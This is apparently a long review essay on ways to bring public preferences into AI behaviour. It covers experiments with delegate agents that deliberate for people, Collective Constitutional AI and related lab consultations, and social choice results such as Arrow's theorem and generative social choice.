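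### Why 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity

Before using budgets, the researchers had groups of five agents write three to ten rules for governing swarms of AI agents. The Policy Writer could end a discussion after any round from the fifth to the twentieth if it judged that another round would not change the policy. It ended all 1,000 discussions after the fifth round.

The agents in this experiment represented simulated personas, drawn from a set of 368 that a language model had written. Before the discussion, each persona named the one rule it most wanted. Afterwards, 90% found that rule in their group's policy, and the average rating for how well the policy represented them was 4.65 out of 5. The researchers also showed each persona a policy from a group in which it had no agent. For these policies, 69% found their rule and the average rating was 3.97.

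So having an agent take part in the deliberation did make a difference. But 69% is high for a policy written by strangers, which suggests that the personas wanted much the same things to begin with. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kind of action. Less obvious ideas were rare. For example, only 35 policies protected agents that report problems, the way laws protect human whistleblowers.

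The format made agreement even easier. Five agents with one favourite rule each can fit all five rules into a list of ten without giving anything up, so their quick agreement does not show that they can settle a real conflict.

That is why the researchers turned to budgets like the one A, B and C had to divide. On AI and the economy, for example, a group had to divide the money among encouraging growth, protecting human jobs, taxing AI companies to fund public services, and paying everyone a basic income.

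### The experiment with 746 people

The budget task was also the basis of a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited participants in the United States with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. After they excluded 68 people who failed an attention check, 746 remained. Each person went through three processes in random order, with a different topic each time:

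- In direct discussion, the person wrote their own messages in a chat with four agents that played simulated personas.
- With delegate agents, an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in a chat with four other agents.
- With a single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the person, read mock interviews with four simulated personas, and wrote and revised the budget alone.

Each chat lasted three rounds, and all the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

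At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, delegate agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Participants also gave quick ratings during each process and completed two questionnaires after it, one on satisfaction and one on procedural justice, which is how fair people find the way a decision is made. The procedural justice questionnaire asked, for example, whether the process had been free of bias.

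The table shows each process's lead over the single AI in standard deviations, so that the different scales can be compared. The last column is the first lead divided by the second.

| Measure | Delegate agents' lead | Direct discussion's lead | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final 1–10 rating | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
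| Procedural justice questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Anthis and colleagues report that delegate agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in procedural justice. The 68% matches the satisfaction questionnaire, which shows the largest gain of the three satisfaction measures. On the final ratings, delegates closed a little over half of the gap. The procedural justice result is stronger, since the remaining difference between delegates and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

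### Did people change their minds?

Deliberation is supposed to change the people who take part, but delegate agents do most of the deliberating for them. Low and colleagues leave open whether people whose agents deliberate for them would change their own views. Anthis and colleagues measured this by asking participants to divide the budget themselves before and after each process. Their allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points with direct discussion and 13.9 with delegate agents.

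People moved significantly more when they spoke for themselves than when they delegated. Delegation also seems to preserve almost all of the effect, but this is less certain because some of the 13.9 points could be noise. People who split 100 points among four priorities will probably give somewhat different numbers a few minutes later anyway, and the experiment had no group that answered twice with nothing in between, so it could not measure that change.

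### Complaints about lost agency

The most common reason participants gave for liking a delegate was that it had represented them accurately. Others felt shut out. One reported having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", another felt that "my agent was steamrolled", and a third wanted people to stay involved after the beginning. Some participants also criticized direct discussion, including one who struggled to keep up with the bots.

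People were more satisfied with direct discussion, and the gap hardly changed when the researchers accounted for how accurately people thought their agent had represented them and whether it had said things they would not say. Nothing else the researchers measured explained the gap either. Perhaps people simply value speaking for themselves, in which case a better agent would not make up the difference.

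The researchers varied how cooperative each agent was. People whose agents were less cooperative, and so pushed harder for their preferences, liked delegation more relative to direct discussion.

### One real person in each group

That preference would be more worrying in a group of real people. Each participant in this experiment was grouped with four simulated personas, so when a participant's agent won more than a fair share, it did so at the expense of personas who filled in no questionnaire. Four real people in their place might have been less satisfied. In a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions, the researchers confirmed that less cooperative agents gain influence. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

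The experiment also measured how people felt about the process, not whether the group's budget was better. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that changes in collective outcomes are hard to identify with such a simple task. A participant can like having an agent argue for them even if the single AI would have produced the same budget.

The wording of the final rating questions may have added to this. The question about delegates described an agent "who advocated for your views". The question about the single AI described a Policy Writer that reasoned by itself "without any additional input", and did not mention that it had first interviewed the participant. This could have lowered the single AI's 6.1 rating, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because participants also rated delegates higher during the process, before they saw these questions.

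A bigger limitation of the experiment is that participants were present while their agents spoke, since they gave ratings after each round. Delegate agents are meant to free people from having to be there. Habermolt's users were absent, and few of them ever came back to correct anything.

### Amplifying people

Anthis and colleagues recommend delegate agents as "an amplifier of human input rather than a replacement". Earlier researchers made the same distinction. Hidalgo did not want to hand democracy over to "a senate of digital twins". Jarrett and colleagues built their representatives to simulate discussions, and warn against using them as substitutes for human accountability. Ashkinaze and colleagues expect human focus groups would be more useful than simulated ones if money and recruitment were no obstacle.

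If the aim is amplification, it matters little that delegates scored 0.7 points out of 10 lower than direct discussion. Nobody will convene a citizens' assembly for every technical rule an AI company writes, and for most of those rules the realistic alternative is that the public has no say. Delegates could help in those cases even if they are worse than attending in person.

The harder problem is how much users must tell their agents. On Habermolt, a fresh interview on each topic seemed to bring out more varied opinions than old notes did, but every interview takes up some of the time that delegation was meant to save. An agent that joins fifteen discussions after one conversation can represent its user in more places, but it has less information about the user's views in each discussion.

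## The case for a single model that takes in public input

A single model that takes in public input requires less of people's time than delegation, because they state their views once and the model uses them in every later conversation. A developer asks a sample of the public how an AI system should behave, turns the answers into written principles, and trains or instructs the model to follow them.

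A single model trained on public input also takes less computation to run, because it can answer without a deliberation. In the Google DeepMind experiment, five agents exchanged 15 messages to settle one budget, and they would have needed as many again for the next.

A single model is also easier to audit. Anyone can read a list of principles and, if the developer publishes the votes, check how much support each one had. A discussion among five agents is much harder to check, because the transcript may not show why the budget changed. A single model also has no other agents to conform to, which removes one source of distortion, although it may still weigh people's views in ways nobody can see.

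### One question, three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a single model can be pluralistic. Each leads to a very different answer to a question like "Would universal basic income help the US economy?", where people disagree about both the facts and what matters.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. If asked about a basic income, the model might explain that it could reduce poverty, that it could weaken the incentive to work, and that economists disagree about the size of both effects. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a window that is too wide makes fringe views look as credible as well-supported ones.

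A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever viewpoint the user requests. If a user asks for a libertarian view of basic income, for example, it gives one that libertarians would recognise. This suits people who want help writing or thinking from their own standpoint. But the model may produce a stereotype if the requested label is as broad as "conservative".

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Suppose 45% of Americans think a basic income would help, 35% think it would hurt and 20% are unsure. If the model is asked 100 times, about 45 of its answers should be that a basic income would help. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a person who asks once gets one of the three answers at random.

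A developer can't maximise all three at once. For example, a model that always sets out every side of the basic income debate will never match the population's mix of short answers.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation in San Francisco, tried the single-model approach with the American public. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the result as, to their knowledge, the first language model trained on principles that came from the public. They proceeded as follows:

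1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography but not by race, which its tools did not cover. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.
2. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. After 30 votes, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
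3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.
4. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus, the estimated share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other.
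5. They took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic already used for its model Claude. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

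Group-aware consensus scores a statement by multiplying the groups' agreement rates, so a statement needs support in every group to score well. Suppose one group has 80 people and the other has 20. If 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. If 80% of each group agrees, the score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. A plain vote would rate the two statements equally, because each has 80% support overall.

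Even the second statement would have missed the 0.723 cut-off. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to pass. So the rule stopped the large group from imposing principles on the small one, but it also dropped anything only the small group cared about. The resulting constitution mostly records what people already agreed on. They agreed on a lot, as the median statement scored 0.70.

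About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, disability and religion. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful and the standard model slightly more harmless. Its lead in harmlessness was barely significant and corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

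The public model's answers to survey questions about political opinions matched people's own answers slightly less well than the standard model's did, by two to three percentage points, for people ranging from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. Public input therefore made the model less pluralistic by the distributional measure. But the participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and people who want that may not want it to share their politics.

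The researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. The raters also came from a separate platform, so it is unclear whether the 1,002 participants would have approved of the model they had shaped.

A public principle may still be unclear in practice. At an OpenAI event published as *Collective Alignment* (2024), Kevin Feng of the University of Washington discussed a rule telling a model to consider both sides of political controversies. If a Canadian user asks how the Green Party's climate policy compares with those of three other parties, the rule doesn't specify which sides to consider, so the model has to decide.

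### What laboratories have done since

OpenAI funded ten teams to test democratic methods for writing AI rules, then formed its own team to work on such methods. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the ideal answer is debatable. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by how well they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

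People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. That is encouraging, but some of the agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences and not from the Spec. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

To turn the disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI had a reasoning model search for patterns and test its own proposals, while a researcher read the responses and drafted others. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

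Rankings alone do not show why people prefer an answer, so *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published around 15,000 criteria, covering 986 prompts, that participants in the OpenAI study had rated or written themselves. Some of these criteria conflict. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants favoured both leaving out religious commentary and including relevant Islamic context.

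The full dataset keeps such conflicts. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. On basic income, its criteria include evidence from real trials and thorough arguments on both sides, which is close to Overton pluralism.

A single score can describe a group's preferences quite well but predict its members' choices poorly. In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on these criteria matched the group's combined ranking of each pair of answers about 75% of the time, but predicted an individual's choice between the two a little over 60% of the time.

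Anthropic has since moved towards gathering views through conversations. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, so public influence over its text could matter a great deal. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which "might inform" the constitution. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. The number of interviews is large, but people who already use Claude are not a representative public, and neither project gave participants a vote on the constitution.

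Global Dialogues is CIP's international series of consultations. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announces a round on how far people trust AI agents to act for them and which trade-offs they would accept, such as between convenience and oversight. CIP developed the round with the Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum, which includes Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, Meta and Microsoft. CIP's earlier work found that people in Asia had relatively high trust in AI companies and lower trust in governments, while the reverse was true in Europe. The amount of oversight people wanted often followed this pattern, so one worldwide default could easily suit one region and not the other.

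### How pooled comparisons can lose a minority

The main objection to a single model is that standard preference training favours majorities. When there are two possible answers, as in the earlier 80–20 example, training can make the minority's preferred answer rare. When a third answer is a compromise that everyone would have accepted, training can also pass over it.

Suppose 100 people compare three answers about basic income. One is in favour, one is against and one sets out both sides. Sixty people like the answer in favour best and the answer against least, and the other 40 rank those two the other way round. Everyone is 100% satisfied with their favourite, 70% with the balanced answer and 0% with their least favourite.

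| Answer | Share of comparisons won | Satisfaction of the 60 | Satisfaction of the 40 | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 60% | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Both sides | 50% | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Against | 40% | 0 | 100 | 40 |

A reward model trained on all these comparisons ranks the answers by the share they win, so the answer in favour scores highest. The balanced answer would have satisfied people more on average and left nobody badly off, but the comparisons don't show this because they record which answer someone prefers and not by how much. If the same 60 people are the majority on the next ten questions, the other 40 can lose every time.

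Sorensen and colleagues cite experiments, including their own, in which standard alignment seemed to make models less distributionally pluralistic. Collective Constitutional AI avoids part of this problem by using group-aware consensus to choose its principles. But a model still has to judge which response is "most respectful", and people may disagree about that as much as they do about basic income.

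### Replies to the objection

One reply is to model groups of raters separately. Sorensen and colleagues mention work by Fleisig and colleagues that predicts how specific groups would rate an answer. With separate predictions for the 60 and the 40, a developer could choose the answer whose lowest group score is highest, which is the balanced one. This requires ratings of how strongly people feel, not only comparisons. The OpenAI participants gave such ratings, on a scale from −10 to 10. Someone must also define the groups, and each group's predicted score still averages out the views of members who disagree with most of their group.

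Developers can also train a separate reward model for each value and combine the scores with public weights. The criteria in CoVal allow something similar, since a critic can remove one and check whether the ranking of models changes. When preferences are split, any single score still "necessarily encodes a particular compromise", as Hitzig and colleagues put it, but people can at least argue about the weights if they can see them.

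Steerability avoids the compromise by giving different people different answers. OpenAI invests in personalisation because "no single default will satisfy everyone". This works well for private advice, where the answer one person gets need not affect anyone else.

### When one answer has to bind everyone

A person who asks about basic income can read both sides without choosing, but a legislature has to pass or reject the bill. Similarly, the three people with 100 points have to agree on one budget. An Overton-pluralistic model would only describe their three positions, and a steerable model would give each person the budget they already preferred, so neither would produce a shared budget.

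A distributionally pluralistic model would pick one of the three budgets at random. Each person would have a one-in-three chance of scoring 100 and a two-in-three chance of scoring 40, which averages 60. Averaging the budgets would give everyone 60 for certain. The lottery is fair in advance, but it always leaves one person better off and two worse off than they would be with the average budget.

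A summary of all views is therefore not enough for a shared decision. A single model can also make the decision, as the single AI in the DeepMind experiment did, but it then needs a rule for weighing one person's loss against another's. Without one, the model will default to whatever weighting it learned in training. Supporters can reasonably answer that the rule belongs in the constitution, which the public can help write.

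How much that help matters depends on who makes the final decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks arrangements from level 0, where a company decides alone, to level 5, where democratic bodies also control how and when the public decides. At level 1, public input informs the company, which interprets it as it likes. At level 2, the public's decision takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand. From level 3, the public's decision is binding. Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's survey both belong at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues report that one clause from the public constitution was used to train a deployed model.

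Companies have some reason to keep the final decision for now. OpenAI notes that its participants judged responses in isolation, without weighing, for example, a preference for permitting erotica against the safety of children. Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding a company to the decisions of people who lack the relevant information. Giving participants more time to learn and talk would help, and a single-model programme could do this before training begins, but it would then have to cover the cost of discussion that it had saved by leaving it out.

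## The case for voting and averaging without discussion

Supporters of voting and averaging want to use a published formula to set in advance how much each person's view will count, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The approach comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions. Its theorists can prove how a voting or averaging rule will behave for every possible set of votes, which nobody can do for a conversation between language models.

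*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) argues that AI developers need social choice theory because they already combine people's preferences, often by rules they have not examined. In one of the paper's examples, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% prefer an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between the floors, so each floor gets 26% of the votes and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

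Reward models have a similar weakness. The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates, and a language model easily produces many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a more basic failure of reward models. If everyone prefers X to Y, every standard voting rule ranks X higher, but a reward model may not, because the same parameters have to fit all the comparisons and the best overall fit can rank Y above X.

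### When a majority is likely to be right

The oldest argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as a result about majority votes between two options. If one option is correct, every voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right grows with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

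If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With eleven voters, the majority is right 92.2% of the time. By the same theorem, majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

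Christian List, a philosopher who works on group decisions, described an example in an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*. In the 1990s, Nicholas Miller used multiple-choice exams from the University of Maryland and added an imaginary student who answered every question with the class's most common answer. This student scored much higher than the real students' average.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Suppose the copies give identical answers on half of all questions and err independently on the other half, and each copy is right 70% of the time on both halves. A majority vote among three copies is then right 74.2% of the time, and adding more copies can't raise that above 85%. If the copies always gave identical answers, voting wouldn't improve accuracy at all.

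Using different models helps only to the extent that their knowledge differs. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-agent decision making* that large models' training data overlap substantially, so adding more models soon brings little new knowledge. They recommend using a few agents whose knowledge is as independent as possible.

Human groups have this problem too. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in tension, and that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises. But they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

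They also note that the theorem's main metaphysical assumption is that an objectively correct option exists. So the theorem could support a hospital panel's vote on which patient is more likely to survive on the ventilator, but not its vote on whether a scientist's future research should count.

Majority rule has a separate justification for questions like that, one that doesn't require a correct answer. In *Democracy, deliberation, and voting*, List pairs Condorcet's theorem with one by Kenneth May about fair procedure. May's theorem shows that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. It gives a result for any set of votes, treats all voters alike, and treats both options alike. Also, when a voter switches toward an option, the switch never hurts that option and breaks any tie in its favor.

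### What Arrow's theorem rules out

With three or more options, no rule has such a clean justification. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, and asked for three things:

- Whatever rankings people submit, the rule produces a complete and consistent group ranking.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put Z.

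Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which the group always adopts one particular person's strict preferences, meets all three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls the result "startling".

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters that shows the difficulty:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
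| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Majorities prefer X to Y (12 to 11), Y to Z (13 to 10), and Z to X (15 to 8). These majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

Three well-known rules then produce three different winners. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, X over Y, so Y wins.

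Arrow's theorem leaves room for good voting rules, though it is sometimes taken to mean that there are none. Majority rule still works for two options. Rules like the three above keep the first two conditions and give up the third, which is a real drawback but perhaps a tolerable one. The theorem concerns rankings, so it does not cover rules that use numerical scores, provided that a score of 60 from one person means the same as a 60 from another. Majorities also cannot form a circle if an odd number of voters all judge the options along one scale, such as from strict to lenient, and each prefers options closer to their own position.

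A rule can also choose at random. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which assign probabilities to the options so that no other option or lottery would be more popular on average. For the 23 voters, the lottery gives X a probability of 3/11, Y 7/11 and Z 1/11. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a mix by having it compete against versions of itself.

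Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when each rater makes one comparison, this method gives the best possible worst-case guarantee on average satisfaction. When raters' choices closely follow their preferences, the worst-case loss under standard reward learning is at least about twice as large. So besides impossibility results, the theory gives developers reasons to prefer one training method to another.

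### The discursive dilemma

Majorities can also contradict themselves when questions are logically connected. Suppose A, B and C must decide whether to adopt a law against excessive government surveillance. All three agree that they should adopt it if and only if agencies collect more data than they need and the law would stop them.

| | Do agencies collect too much? | Would the law stop them? | Adopt the law? |
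|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three people are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for the law and rejects the law itself. This is called the discursive dilemma. In 2002, List and Philip Pettit proved that when propositions are connected in this way, no rule that decides each one separately and treats all people and all propositions alike can always avoid contradictions.

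The group adopts the law if it votes only on the reasons and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. Both procedures are democratic, and the outcome depends on which one the group uses.

This matters for constitutions like the one from Collective Constitutional AI, where each statement passed or failed on its own. Principles that each have broad support could together imply something most people reject. Discussion might reveal the contradiction but would not necessarily remove it, since A, B and C could understand one another perfectly and still hold the same views.

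### Average against median

The three budgets show how much the result depends on the rule, even when everyone's numbers stay the same. As before, A wants (70, 10, 10, 10), B wants (10, 70, 10, 10) and C wants (10, 10, 40, 40). The average, (30, 30, 20, 20), scored 60 for everyone.

The median for each priority is the middle of the three requests. The requests for the first priority are 70, 10 and 10, so its median is 10. The other three medians are also 10, because at least two people request only 10 points for each priority. The medians add up to 40 instead of 100, so the group has to scale them up, which gives (25, 25, 25, 25).

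A and B both differ from this budget by 45 points on one priority and by 15 on each of the other three, so they each score 55. C differs by 15 on every priority, so it scores 70.

| Rule | Group budget | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (30, 30, 20, 20) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rescaled median | (25, 25, 25, 25) | 55 | 55 | 70 |

People often recommend the median because extreme values have little effect on it. Here, every strong preference counts as extreme, so the median reflects none of them, and C does best because C's requested budget was the most even. With a single rating, the median also prevents anyone from pulling the result towards their own view by exaggerating, but rescaling can undo this.

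The average looks fairer in this case, but it may not treat people equally in others. If two more people shared A's view, the average would move to (46, 22, 16, 16), and A would score 76 while B and C each scored 52. People with different values may disagree about whether that is unfair or is what three people out of five deserve, but an explicit rule at least makes clear what they are arguing about.

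### Generative social choice

Averaging works for numerical answers such as budgets, but not for written ones such as two paragraphs about abortion. People can vote on written statements instead, but the best statement may not be on the ballot. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) mentions the Brexit referendum, which offered no options between staying in the European Union and leaving it.

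Their solution is to have a language model write the options while a voting rule chooses among them. The goal is a short list of statements that represents a population in proportion to its views. The rule uses the model for two tasks, which they call queries:

- The generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement with the highest possible r-th highest rating in the group. If r is 1, the statement only has to delight one person. If r is the size of the whole group, it has to satisfy even the person who likes it least.
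- The discriminative query takes one person and one statement, and predicts how that person would rate it.

With 100 people and a list of five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The procedure is as follows:

1. The generative query, with r set to 20, produces a statement.
2. The discriminative query predicts everyone's rating of it. The 20 people with the highest predicted ratings are now represented by this statement and drop out.
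3. The procedure repeats with the remaining 80 people, then 60, then 40, then 20.

If both queries work perfectly, the list satisfies balanced justified representation, which means that no group of 20 or more people would all rate the same statement at or above some level, such as "excellently", while all rating their assigned statements below that level.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a group existed, and consider the round in which its first member dropped out. The whole group was still there at the start of that round, so the generative query could have returned the statement they all like. It must therefore have returned one that at least 20 people rate just as highly. Everyone who dropped out in that round was among the 20 who liked it most, so the first group member to drop out was well represented, which contradicts the assumption.

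The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not only those on a ballot. But it protects only people who could agree on something, and the last 20 people may have little in common except that they weren't chosen earlier.

### The abortion survey

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion for the current version of the paper. Participants answered open questions, summarised their position, and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally".

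GPT-4o performed both queries. When it predicted a person's ratings of statements without having seen those ratings, its average error was 0.93 points. When the true ratings behind two predictions differed, the predictions were in the right order 86.7% of the time.

Writing statements was harder because GPT-4o was poor at finding groups of people who already agreed with one another, though it wrote good statements for such groups. The researchers therefore used clustering software to find the groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

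Of the five final statements, three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of these people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". (An earlier version of the work by Fish and colleagues, on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, had 93 out of 100 people "mostly" or "perfectly" represented, but on a different scale.)

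A much simpler method came close to these results. When the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's written answers and asked for five representative statements, 78 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented. The average rating was 5.15 out of 6, compared with 5.31 for the full procedure. The stronger argument for the full procedure is its guarantee, which the survey gives some support. A violation requires at least 20 people who would prefer a statement from the other list in the way the guarantee forbids. The largest group with such a preference had five members for the full procedure and nine for the simple method. However, this check covered only the ten statements that people rated.

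Like an Overton-pluralistic answer, though, the list describes opinion without deciding anything.

### If the predictions are wrong

The proof assumes perfect queries, but GPT-4o's predictions were off by almost a point on average. If the predictions are wrong about a minority's views, the procedure could leave that minority out and still appear to have a mathematical guarantee.

In *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) agree that the original guarantee breaks down when the queries return inaccurate results. They prove a weaker guarantee that declines gradually as errors grow. Suppose no prediction is off by more than one level, and each generated statement attracts at least 80% as many supporters as the best possible one. The new guarantee then protects groups of 25 instead of 20, and only against being more than two levels worse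 off than they could be. They also prove that no procedure can improve on the two-level limit.

This is an improvement, but the theorem depends on the largest error, and we can infer little about that from an average error of 0.93. If even one prediction could be off by three levels on the seven-point scale, the guarantee would be meaningless, because it would allow a shortfall of six levels, the full range of the scale.

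Fish and colleagues have a better reply, which they call "trust, but verify". Participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the model's list, and the group adopts the list only if none of the participants' statements reveals a violation. If one does, the group can run the procedure again or choose a list using only statements that people have voted on. A bad model can then waste people's time but cannot lead the group to adopt an unrepresentative list, at least compared with what the participants wrote. The extra round of voting uses some of the human effort that the predictions were meant to save.

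Boehmer and colleagues also built a version that needs only unstructured text, such as online comments, and a word limit. On comments about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, its lists scored 3.54 out of 6 for satisfaction, compared with 3.06 for a single prompt containing the same comments. GPT-4o produced these scores, using a different and more expensive prediction method, so they are not evidence of what residents would think.

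*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) criticises the original framework for assuming that a model will maximise an objective when told to. Its alternative applies the fairness rule at each step as the model writes. One version aims for the statement that is best for the least satisfied person.

### Minorities and a single statement

Sometimes a group needs one statement instead of five. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, is a poor choice for finding common ground because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that voters consider interchangeable and one that insults a minority. The Schulze method selects the insulting statement if a slight majority prefers it.

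The proposed rule gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. If 30% of voters all prefer the same 70% of possible statements to a given statement, they can block it. The minority in the example prefers 99% of the statements to the insult, so it can block the insult even if it is small.

Because there are infinitely many possible statements, the group has to estimate these percentages from a sample. Chooi and colleagues prove how many statements and voters are enough, and that no method can always succeed with substantially fewer. In tests on simulated preferences, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have vetoed. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, but they did significantly worse when they were not properly tuned to the population. The veto also depends on which model writes the sample, since a model that wrote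 mostly insults would make insults hard to block.

### Putting the rule into training

Conitzer and colleagues suggest several points in the training of AI systems where developers could use a voting rule. For example, a developer could have a jury, rather than one person, rank the possible answers to a prompt, then combine the rankings using a chosen rule and train the reward model on the result.

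Another option is to predict how each member of a representative sample would rate an answer, and combine the predictions into one reward for training the model. The most radical proposal skips this training and simulates a vote whenever someone asks a question. The system writes many candidate answers, predicts how members of a representative group would judge them without discussing them, and returns the winner.

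They expect such systems to be fairer, miss fewer important considerations and win wider acceptance. But they acknowledge that a voting rule does not determine who gets a vote or which answers are on the ballot, and those choices may matter as much as the rule.

### Unexamined preferences

Deliberative democrats object that a vote records whatever people think at the time. If C does not know that existing law covers the third priority, the average will include C's mistake. On this view, a rule can treat everyone's input fairly and still produce a decision that few people would support after hearing the facts and one another's reasons.

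This is a serious objection, because people may not have settled preferences to report. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on kidney allocation that studied how people become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences. Participants in the abortion survey had time to think, taking a median of 26 minutes to complete it, but they did not hear anyone else's arguments.

One reply is that people can discuss a question first and vote afterwards. Aggregation rules work just as well on considered views as on hasty ones, and most discussions need some rule at the end anyway. Discussion may even make aggregation easier. For example, if it leads people to see an issue as a choice along one scale, the circular majorities associated with Arrow's theorem become less likely.

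That reply supports discussion among people more than discussion among their agents. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers should correct people's answers towards their supposed "true" values, and worry that someone could use such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. An agent makes such a correction when it changes its position because it assumes its user would have been persuaded. A plain vote counts only views that people expressed, even if some are mistaken.

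## The case for leaving deliberation to people

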